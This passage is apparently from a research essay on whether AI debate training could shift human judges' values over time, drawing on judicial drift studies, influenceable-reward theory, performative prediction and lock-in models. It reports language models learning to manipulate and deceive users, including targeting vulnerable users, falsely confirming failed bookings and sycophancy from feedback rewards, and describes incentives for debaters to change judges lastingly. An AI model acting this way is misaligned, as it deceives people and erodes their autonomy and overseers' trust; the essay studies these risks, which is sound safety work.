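The change also spread beyond the subject taught, as value drift would. According to the 2017 draft, ideas such as "optimal deterrence" moved from one area of law to another. But a judge who gives longer sentences may have kept her values and come to believe that long sentences prevent more crime. Rulings alone don't show whether a judge's values changed or only her beliefs.

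A course is quite different from a debate, because the judges spent weeks with teachers they had reason to respect and no opposing team answered each lecture. Econlib quotes the published article's explanation that economics was especially persuasive to judges because it is a rigorous social science. A debate judge is probably more guarded. The study is evidence that experienced judges can change for years after a short course, but it is a much weaker guide to how far weekly debates would move them.

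The accumulation model treats every judge as separate, but judges may influence one another. In the 2017 draft, judges whose colleagues had taken the course also began to use more economic language. If judges in a pool discuss the debates, a shift in some of them could spread to others who had read quite different debates.

The best-known evidence on people who hear both sides year after year comes from the US Supreme Court. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examines the 26 justices who served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. It uses each justice's votes to estimate their position on a left–right scale in every term. Justices whose time on the Court overlapped link the different periods, so researchers can compare justices who never served together.

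Of the 26 justices, 22 drifted. Twelve moved left, seven right and three in both directions. Some of these changes were large enough to affect the law. Epstein and colleagues calculate that if Sandra Day O'Connor's views had stayed as they were when she joined the Court, she probably would not have cast the deciding vote in 2003 to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme. David Souter started near the middle of the Court and ended close to its most liberal member.

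The justices' paths fit more than one version of the model, so change may level off in some people and keep accumulating in others who do the same job. Earl Warren moved left in his first couple of terms and then stayed put. Anthony Kennedy also moved left early on and had been stable since the early 1990s. Souter became more liberal in nearly every term.

Hearing cases may not have caused these changes. Epstein and colleagues do not establish a cause, and mention the party of the president, public opinion and pressure from colleagues as possibilities. There is no comparison group of similar lawyers who never joined the Court, and almost anyone's politics might change over thirty years. Justices also write long opinions, argue with the same few colleagues and see the consequences of their rulings in the news. Someone who reads a debate and clicks on a winner does none of these things. The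 finding is good evidence that people with firm, well-informed views can change them, but it does not show how quickly debate judges' values might drift.

The justices did not always recognize how their own views had changed. Harry Blackmun voted in 1972 to keep existing death penalty laws, and in 1994 he said he would no longer support the death penalty. In an interview between those dates, he said that he was no more liberal than before and that the Court had moved. Hugo Black also denied that his constitutional philosophy had changed, although his votes became steadily more conservative.

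The mix of left and right moves is only weak evidence that the pushes had random directions. A split at least as uneven as twelve to seven would come up about 36% of the time if each justice were equally likely to go either way, but the method partly builds in this balance. When the votes could mean either that every justice had moved equally far in the same direction or that the cases had changed, the method assumes that the cases had changed. If all nine justices had drifted left by the same amount, their scores would show no movement.

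## What debaters gain by changing their judges

Reading many debates may change judges' values even if training doesn't reward debaters for the change. The drift would then be a side effect of debaters winning verdicts, and its size and direction would depend on which winning arguments happened to leave a lasting impression. But if a lasting change in the judges also raised the debaters' reward, training would reinforce the behaviour that caused it, and the drift would probably grow as the debaters improved. Which of these happens depends largely on how many debates the reward covers and whose verdicts count towards it.

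### When changing a person pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's preferences as something an AI system can change. Standard reinforcement learning scores the system's actions with a single reward function that represents what the person wants. The paper instead gives the same person several reward functions, one for each state of mind, and lets the system's actions move the person from one state to another.

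In the main example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him some or leave him alone. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each showing at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten.

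The optimisation horizon is the number of steps that count towards the reward. With a horizon of one step, the system earns the most reward by leaving Bob alone. With a horizon of three or more, it earns the most by converting him, because the total counts his original objection once and his later approval at every step after that. Measuring Bob's opinions more accurately would not change this, since his ratings are sincere throughout.

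Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states of mind, where nothing is random and the change cannot be undone. They compare the highest average reward per step that the system can earn from the changed person and from the unchanged one, each judged by that person's own standards. If the changed person yields more and the horizon is long enough, every best strategy changes the person. The system may lose a lot of reward at first by making the change, but it takes that loss only once, and the gain continues indefinitely.

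A judge's change of view may well fade, which limits the debater's gain. Suppose a debater always argues for paying kidney donors and can choose between two arguments. The first wins 60% of the time. The second wins only 58% of the time but leaves the judge 1 percentage point more likely to side with payment, and this effect fades by about a fifth each week, as in the model of weekly debates. The extra chance of winning later debates adds up to 0.8 points after one more debate, 1.9 after three and 2.3 after four. The second argument is therefore better for the debater only if the reward covers the current debate and at least the next four. If it lowered the chance of winning the current debate by more than 3.9 points, later gains would never make up for the loss. But if even a tenth of the effect were permanent, a reward covering enough later debates would make up for any loss in the current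 one.

### Why short horizons don't remove every incentive

A developer could reward each debater only for the current verdict. This one-step horizon works in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues show that it fails in others. For example, a misleading headline gets more clicks now but leaves the reader disillusioned later. A system rewarded only for the next click will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to get viewers addicted, which takes many steps. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, changing the person becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 6 steps and stops being worthwhile at 16.

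A debater's equivalent of the misleading headline is an argument that wins by changing how the judge weighs things in the moment. For example, a vivid story about a patient waiting for a kidney might lead the judge to give more weight to welfare. If some of that extra weight remains a month later, training has rewarded an argument that causes drift, although the drift itself brought no reward. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive too, because the best strategy leaves the person different from how they would otherwise have been. Earlier researchers mostly reserved the word for cases where the change itself brings the reward.

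The narrower meaning matters for predicting what training will do. In Sheen's thesis on kidney markets, stories had a longer-lasting effect than other approaches. If a story and a set of transplant figures win equally often, a reward based on a single verdict scores them the same, so it neither favours nor discourages the argument with the longer-lasting effect.

Experiments with user feedback show how much a system with a short horizon can learn to influence users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the model's next reply a better rating. The model learned to leave out the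 harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. This is a small-scale version of Bob's case, because one reply changes what the user does and the next reply gets a better rating as a result.

The model also learned to pick out vulnerable users. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave those users that encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Filtering the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others. In conversations about booking tickets, the model had learned to tell users falsely that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

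In these experiments, language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulation. Each simulated user existed only for a conversation of one or two turns, so the study cannot show lasting change. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

More recent work supports the basic mechanism. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes how OpenAI traced an episode of excessive agreement with users to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said had weakened the main reward signal that kept such behaviour in check. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences makes a model more agreeable when agreeable replies are already overrepresented among its highest-scoring ones. This can happen without the model planning to influence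 anyone. Flattery could spread among debaters in the same way if flattering arguments won early debates disproportionately often.

Debate judges are probably harder to exploit individually than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters in their debates on COVID-19 claims. A judge who asks what happens to poor sellers reveals what worries her, and a debater could learn to adapt its case to that worry. Letting judges ask questions may still be worthwhile despite this risk.

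### Which version of the judge to serve

If no horizon is safe in every case, a developer still has to decide which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Changing the person can pay |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | What the person wanted earlier counts for nothing |
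| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Early preferences become entrenched |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the AI system | The system cannot help the person do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Misleading headlines still pay |
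| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All versions of the person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

All eight either reward some unwanted influence or forbid nearly everything. Three of them closely match choices in debate training.

A frozen reward model resembles initial reward, which is based on the preferences people had at the start. Debaters gain nothing by changing the judges after the model is trained, but the system may work to keep people's early views in place. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would earn the most reward by keeping him one and drawing him back if he lost interest. Similarly, debaters trained on the March verdicts would keep learning whatever appealed to the March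 judges, and people whose views had since changed would keep reading those arguments.

Serving people's early preferences also doesn't guarantee that those preferences will survive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system serves this ambition by encouraging him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it. Similarly, if the March judges liked detailed tables of costs and benefits, debaters would learn to supply them, and a year of reading them might put judges off that way of thinking.

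A refreshed reward model is closer to real-time reward because it follows the judges' current views. The calculation in Bob's case then applies again, since the judges' later approval counts. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining may not undo entrenchment, because people whose views have become fixed may express them again.

The timing of the verdict creates a problem for both kinds of reward model. A judge votes after the debate, using the views she holds by then. If she started out opposed to payment and ended up in favour, she votes in favour, and her earlier objection is not counted. This resembles final reward, under which an AI gains by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step, because only the converted Bob gives a rating. Freezing the reward model does not help, since the March judges also voted after reading their debates. Asking for verdicts beforehand would avoid the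 problem, but then the debate could not inform them.

Carroll and colleagues see the same pattern in ordinary training on human feedback, where annotators read a reply before rating it. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. It also requires assuming that every annotator returns to the same starting point before reading the next reply. That assumption fails for debate judges whose values drift.

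ParetoUD would be the cautious choice. A developer following it would reward only outcomes that both the March judge and the September judge preferred to having no debates. Where the two judges disagree about payment, there might be no outcome that both prefer, and the debaters would learn nothing about that question.

No formula for combining a person's views can settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana. When she is tired, she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has energy, she approves of the nudges. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and against the converted Bob. So the developer also has to consider how the change came about, as in the tests for telling learning from drift.

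### What self-play does and does not cancel

The first reason to doubt that debate training directly rewards debaters for changing their judges is that, in the standard design, the reward for a debate depends only on the verdict in that debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also follows this design. Under it, a debater who gives up some chance of winning now to make the judge friendlier next month only loses reward.

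Self-play, in which one model argues both sides, seems to add a second protection. Suppose a debater shifts the judge so that the side favouring payment wins the next debate with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. The copy arguing for payment then has an expected reward of 0.7, and the copy arguing against it has 0.3. These still add up to 1, so the model as a whole gains nothing.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the rewards in the current debate also add up to 1, and training still teaches the model to argue better on both sides. The algorithm adjusts each player's statements according to that player's own reward. If the reward covered many debates and each player kept the same side, the player arguing for payment would learn to shift judges permanently towards payment, and its opponent would learn to shift them back. The model's total reward would never change, but the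 model would keep getting better at lasting persuasion. The judges might end up roughly where they started, or they might change a lot if one side had the easier task.

If the reward ever covers more than one debate, assigning sides at random each time protects judges. A debater who argues for payment today and has an even chance of arguing against it next time gains nothing on average from a judge who leans towards payment. If p is the chance of arguing the same side again, shifting the judge by 10 percentage points is worth an average of (2p − 1) × 10 points in the next debate, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 6 points when p is 0.8.

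Kenton and colleagues note that two earlier projects made debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time. This balances right and wrong answers, but on contested questions the developer would also have to balance the answers' political leaning. A debater could defend the wrong answer in half its debates and still argue for the more liberal position in most of them.

Balancing positions would not be enough if another feature of the debates, such as the debaters' roles, stayed the same from one debate to the next. For example, the mathematics debates run by Kenton and colleagues always had a proposer and a critic. If human judges of such debates gradually became more suspicious of proposals, every future critic would benefit, whatever the subject.

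Whether a debater gains also depends on its opponent. Some developers might train a debater against an older version of itself and update only the newer version. A judge who had grown used to the newer version's style might then favour it whichever side it took, so assigning sides at random would not cancel the advantage. In pure self-play, both players have the same style, so neither gains.

A debater therefore has a direct incentive to change its judges lastingly only if its reward covers several debates and it keeps the same side, role or style from one to the next. Current debate training does not reward debaters across several debates. But some researchers want longer-term rewards in AI training generally, for good reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, criticises the reliance on preference labels from single sessions. *Alignment Myopia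 in Generative AI* (2026) warns that people's immediate preferences are a poor guide to what benefits them over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using long-term measurements of users as constraints or feedback in training.

If the developer penalised debaters for any measured change in the judges' values, training would favour arguments that kept those values fixed, including values the judges had good reason to revise. It might also favour arguments that changed the judges in ways the questionnaire missed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them. Having neither incentive is often preferable, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. A reward that ends with the verdict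 comes close to this, but debaters could still change the judges' values as a side effect.

### Selection through later data

Even a debater rewarded only for the current debate can still learn to act in ways that benefit it in later ones. Krueger and colleagues showed this problem with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point in the next. The learning algorithm counted only the current round, so it should always have defected, but it did not always do so.

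Simple learners did not cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Selecting the best learners had favored behavior that raised later rewards, which the algorithm was supposed to ignore.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The selection step can favour learners whose earlier moves have since been rewarded. A learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating one round ago too, so it tends to have a higher score when learners are compared. The second effect can arise without a population of learners. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

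The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw and used the service less if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users who stayed. The result is evidence that a training method can amplify such changes, but it doesn't show how easily real people change, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to change in these ways.

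In debate, a developer might carry out ten training runs, each with its own judge pool, and regularly copy the best model into the other runs. A natural way to choose the best model is by how often judges agree with the answers it gives without a debate, since the win rate in self-play is always one half. If one run had happened to move its judges towards its model's usual answers, that model would score well and be copied into the other runs. The selection would therefore favour models that had changed their judges, even though no debater was rewarded for doing so.

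Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among different environments so that none of them benefits from changes it made earlier. In debate training, the developer would rotate the models among the judge pools. Context swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly normal levels, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work well in the news simulation, which resembles a pool of judges more closely than the game does.

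Repeated retraining can lengthen the horizon in another way. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. After each deployment, the company retrains the prediction model on the new data. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour follows stable patterns, this process reaches the same strategy as explicit long-term planning. The effective horizon is then the longest period that any of the company's measurements covers.

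This is fairly reassuring for debate, because each verdict covers only one debate, and retraining on verdicts would not by itself give debaters a longer horizon. But if the developer rewarded debaters according to whether judges still agreed with the winning side a month later, that would directly reward lasting persuasion, even if the aim was to favour arguments that survive reflection.

Selection would also have more time to act if debate training never stopped. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and Pfau, 2025) relies on continued training throughout a system's use to keep the system honest. If people judged the debates, the same judges might read debates from many successive versions of a model. The developer would then choose each version partly on the reactions of judges whom earlier versions had influenced.

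The correlation that misled Q-learning may be the most realistic danger, since it requires neither a long-term reward nor competing runs. If debaters use patient stories for several months, judges may come to find such stories more convincing. The stories then win more often, and training makes them more common. Debaters never give up reward now for reward later. The algorithm just reinforces whatever wins, and the stories win partly because the judges have already read so many of them.

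## How changed judges move the training target

Once judges find stories about patients more convincing, a reward model trained on their new verdicts learns that preference. In the kidney example, the developer trains a reward model on the March verdicts, and the debaters learn that arguments about patients' welfare score well. In April the judges read more and better versions of these arguments, and some begin to give welfare more weight. The developer then retrains the reward model on the April verdicts, and it now scores welfare arguments higher than before. In May the debaters adapt to the new scores, and the judges read the resulting arguments.

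This loop might die out after a few rounds, settle at a new balance of values or keep going. No one has measured it with human judges. The evidence consists of mathematical models, simulations and one study of real chat logs. The models predict different outcomes mainly because they differ in whether they assume judges keep any views of their own.

### A perfect fit to verdicts the model has shaped

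Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects them to default, the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version has influenced. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces.

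Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to verdicts. Suppose 70% of judges would side with payment if the reward model had no influence on them, and each point of its forecast above 50% adds a quarter of a point to that share. A forecast of 70% then produces a share of 75%. Retraining raises the forecast to 75%, which raises the share to 76.25%, and with further retraining both settle at about 76.7%. A developer who compared the two would find the reward model perfectly accurate, although almost 7 points of the support come from its own influence.

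A forecast of 90% would do even better on average squared error, the measure in the coin example. Only 80% of judges would side with payment, so the forecast would be 10 points too high, but the error would still fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because more one-sided verdicts are easier to predict. A developer who optimised the reward model for accuracy over the whole loop would therefore have a reason to make the judges more uniform. Neither the stable forecast nor the optimal one matches the 70% that reflects the judges' own views.

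Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does for well-behaved error measures if the model influences the data weakly enough, but they also give an example in which it never does. In a version of that example with judges, everyone votes against payment whenever the reward model forecasts at least half the votes for it, and for payment otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever.

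Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider weak influence unrealistic in practice. Under strong influence, a single stable model may not exist or may take too much computation to find. They prove that there is always a stable mixture, a set of models from which the developer picks one at random each time. This is only limited reassurance for debate training, because a stable mixture can fit the judges' verdicts as well as possible and still be far from what the judges thought before training.

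The theory extends to reinforcement learning, where the system's behaviour can change the reward function. This can happen in debate training when the reward model is refreshed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier methods in this field retrain repeatedly until they reach a stable but suboptimal result. Real data are scarce, and in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to one model after another.

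### Judges who remember earlier debates

In the original theory, people respond only to the current model. Under it, judges would react to the September debaters as if they had never read a debate from March. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) also lets the response depend on the population's present state. In one version, each new state is a mixture of the old state and the full response to the current model. The influence of every earlier model then fades by a fixed proportion each round, much as a judge's shift fades between weekly debates.

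Memory can prevent the loop from settling. In another of their examples, the population's next value is 1 plus ε times its previous value plus ε times the model's value, and each new model copies the population's latest value. Each change is then 2ε times the one before, so when ε is 0.6, the changes grow by 20% a round. Without the term for the population's previous value, each change would be 0.6 times the one before, and the process would settle.

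The example somewhat favours its own conclusion, because it makes memory a second influence as strong as the first. If memory only delays the response to the current model, as in the mixture version, a simple calculation gives the same end point, reached more slowly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also analyses data that depend in any way on the whole history of models, which would cover a judge who never forgets.

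Brown and colleagues consider waiting as a remedy. The organisation keeps using one model until people have stopped adjusting to it, and only then retrains. This can reduce the amount of retraining needed when some groups respond later than others. Judges who read one debate a month, for example, would probably respond later than those who read one a week. But the model still influences the judges, who have time to respond to it fully before the developer collects their verdicts.

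### Hardt's retraining rule

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens when a model strongly influences the data. It splits the data into a stable signal, s, which does not depend on the model, and a part that follows the current model with feedback strength β. If the current model assigns something the value m, the new data have the average value v = s + β × m.

The developer then chooses a new value, a, that makes (a − v)² + δ × a² as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data. The second penalises large values, and δ sets how heavily. At the minimum, the slope 2(a − v) + 2δa is zero, so a = v / (1 + δ). Substituting for v gives the retraining rule:

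next model = (s + β × current model) / (1 + δ)

The model stops changing when the next version equals the current one. Setting both to m gives m × (1 + δ) = s + β × m, and therefore:

settled model = s / (1 + δ − β)

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to this point by β / (1 + δ), so the model settles from any starting point only if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. With no penalty (δ = 0), a feedback strength of β = 1.1 would make the values grow without limit. With the same feedback strength and δ = 0.5, they would settle at 2.5 times the stable signal.

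Hardt concludes optimistically that if the feedback is equally strong for every option, the model converges to a multiple of s, which preserves the ranking of options by s. For example, even if clicks on a website depend 90% on where the model displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality. The size of the values is less reliable, because with β at 0.9 and no penalty, they end up ten times as large as the stable signal.

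### Unequal feedback in the kidney example

Hardt's examples concern things like the time people spend watching a video, so applying the rule to debate judges' values is an analogy. Nobody has measured β for a judge pool, and a real reward model doesn't represent the weight on welfare as a single number. The closest mathematical match is Hardt's version of the rule for models with several weights, each of which can have its own feedback.

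Suppose fresh judges give equal weight to patients' welfare and to protecting poor sellers from pressure, so s is 1 for both. The feedback strength is 0.8 for welfare and 0.2 for protection. This means that when the reward model's weight on welfare rises by one point, the weight on welfare in the judges' next verdicts rises by 0.8 points. For protection, the same change leads to a rise of 0.2 points. This gap could arise if debaters can tell vivid stories about patients but find the pressure of poverty harder to convey. With no penalty, the weight on welfare settles at 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 and the weight on protection at 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

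| Number of retrainings | Welfare | Protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.95 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| Settled | 5.00 | 1.25 | 4.0 |

A pool that started with an even balance ends up with a ratio of 4 to 1. For example, a payment scheme might bring a small gain in welfare, scored at 3, and put heavy pressure on poor sellers, scored at 9. The first reward model compares 3 with 9 and scores the opponents of payment higher. After six retrainings, it compares about 11.9 with 11.25 and scores the supporters higher. With monthly retraining, this reversal takes half a year, during which the stable signal does not change.

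If the feedback strength were 0.8 for both considerations, both weights would settle at 5 and the balance would stay even. If fresh judges gave protection twice as much weight as welfare, equal feedback would preserve that ratio. Equal feedback strengthens the values judges already have without changing their relative importance.

Stronger values still affect the reward. For yes-or-no outcomes such as verdicts, Hardt shows that the same rule can apply to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose fresh judges favour payment by 3 to 2, or 60%. With β at 0.8 and no penalty, the logarithm of the odds grows fivefold. This raises the odds from 1.5 to about 7.6, which means 88% favour payment. The majority still favours payment, but the minority has shrunk from 40% to 12%, and the debater arguing for payment receives a much larger share of the reward. A question on which fresh judges split evenly would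 stay at 50%.

The penalty on large values reduces the imbalance in the kidney example. At δ = 1, the weight on welfare settles at 1 / (2 − 0.8), or 0.83, and the weight on protection at 1 / (2 − 0.2), or 0.56, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. At δ = 4 the ratio is 1.14 to 1, but the weights have shrunk to 0.24 and 0.21, so the reward model scores a strong argument barely higher than a weak one. A developer who scaled the weights back up before training the debaters would restore much of the influence the penalty had removed.

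Hardt's other remedy is to rescale the whole model to a fixed size after every retraining. When the feedback is equal and positive, this recovers the direction of the stable signal, however strong the feedback is. It does not restore the balance in the kidney example, where the two weights still settle at about 1.5 to 1 if the developer rescales them so that their squares add up to 1. Hardt's proof for unequal feedback requires that the feedback not change the direction of the stable signal, but here it tilts that direction towards welfare.

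Resistance from judges would not necessarily preserve the balance either. If judges grew tired of patients' stories and moved away from whatever the model favoured, β for welfare might be −0.5. The weight on welfare would then settle at 0.67, and the reward would tilt towards protection.

### Estimating the feedback from successive models

A developer who doesn't know β may be able to work it out. Hardt proves that three successive models are enough if s and β stay constant. Subtracting the rule for one round from the rule for the next removes s, so each change in the model equals β / (1 + δ) times the previous change. In the table, the weight on welfare goes from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44, so the changes are 0.8 and 0.64. Dividing the second by the first gives the feedback strength of 0.8. The stable signal is then 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. After two retrainings, the developer could predict the eventual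 ratio of 4 to 1 and recover the even balance that fresh judges would have.

The method works only while the model is still changing from one version to the next. If the developer starts checking after the loop has settled, every model is the same as the last and there are no changes to compare. The developer then can't tell whether a ratio of 4 to 1 came from feedback or from people who always cared four times as much about welfare.

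Outside events can also make the method fail. Suppose the debates have no influence, but a campaign by patients raises the judges' own weight on welfare from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.44. The successive models would match the table exactly, and the developer would calculate a feedback strength of 0.8 when the true figure is 0. Hardt notes that if s or β changes from round to round, the ratio of successive changes no longer identifies β without further assumptions.

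Memory in the judges causes a subtler error. If they move only a quarter of the way to their full response each month, the weight on welfare goes from 1 to 1.2 to 1.39. The method then estimates a feedback strength of 0.95 and a stable signal of 0.25, when the true values are 0.8 and 1. It still predicts the right end point of 5, but it makes the judges appear to have hardly any views of their own.

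Sampling error is probably the most common obstacle to estimating s this way. For a share around 75%, an estimate from 200 independent verdicts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In the example where support for payment rises from 70% to 75% and then to 76.25%, the second change is smaller than that error, and the method would divide one noisy difference by another. Verdicts from people who had read none of the debates would give a more direct estimate of s.

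### If judges have no stable signal

Hardt's optimism depends on a part of the judges' views that the model does not influence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does not include such a part. In its setup, users pick the outputs they like best, the developer retrains the model on those picks, and the users' preferences then move a small step towards the new model's average output, with nothing pulling them back to where they started.

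Without outside data, the process has one possible end point for each kind of output, where the model produces only that kind and users prefer it. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely, which they call winner lock-in. If debate judges behaved like these users, an accidental early preference for patient stories could decide the outcome of the run.

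One experiment tested the idea with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the images instead. But the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so they could cover at most 18% of the distance in 20 rounds. Most of the convergence on one category must have come from repeatedly selecting for a strong initial preference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection amplifies a preference than that changing preferences matter much.

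Outside data made a large difference. When 90% of the training images in each round came from a fixed, evenly balanced set of real images, the model's output stayed nearly even whichever preference the users started with. When half came from that set, four kinds of image that would each make up 10% of an even output still made up about 6% to 8% each after 20 rounds. The theorem covers a much smaller range of cases, because at the experiment's settings its formula guarantees a single end point only if less than about one ten-billionth of the data comes from the users' picks. Wei and colleagues describe the formula's constants as worst-case values.

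The closest equivalent in debate training would be to keep mixing in verdicts that the loop has not influenced. The number needed depends on how strongly judges return to their earlier views on their own. The Dallas participants moved back towards their old policy views, which suggests that people have something like a stable signal, but judges might not get a similar break from debates.

### Lock-in through mutual trust

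*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to an AI system, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated belief as much as one's own.

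People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice and report greater confidence, which the AI's next report passes back to them. The outcome depends on the product (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N is the number of participants, including the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's own measurements eventually lead the group to the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows faster than evidence comes in, early errors outweigh everything learned later, and the group is certain to settle on a false value. In simulations, every run converged on the truth when the product was 0.9 and on a false value when it was 1.1.

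For 200 judges and one AI system, equal trust in both directions would cross the threshold at only about 0.07. This figure assumes that the AI adds up the 200 reports as separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged them, giving each a weight of 1/200, the judges would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross it. A reward model that predicts the share of judges on each side seems closer to an average. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

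The threshold corresponds to a feedback strength of 1 in Hardt's rule without a penalty. Above it, each pass through the loop amplifies its input. The kidney question has no true value, so only part of the result applies. A group could still become confident and uniform because its members keep hearing their own opinions from a source that seems independent.

To see how this might work with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people's views on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from an online debating forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about the middle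 to around 0.9. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. Language models may also agree more readily than people do.

The same study looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. If models learn from users and then influence them, that variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, it did at all three version changes with enough data.

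Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two results were clearly distinguishable from chance. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people wanted help with, which may change even if their beliefs don't. The logs make a loop between people and models somewhat more plausible, but they are weak evidence that such a loop changes anyone's values.

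### Retraining or freezing the reward model

A developer can break the loop by freezing the reward model, but regular retraining has benefits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured these benefits in preference training without debate. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between pairs of the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on them and optimised the language model against it. They used a larger, fixed reward model in place of human labellers and also to measure true quality.

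When the reward model was trained only once, strong optimisation eventually made the language model's true score collapse below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even under strong optimisation in most versions of the method. The gains became small after about three rounds, and the language model still exploited some of the reward model's errors. Because the labeller was fixed, the experiment measures only the benefit of retraining, not the harm that could result if judges change.

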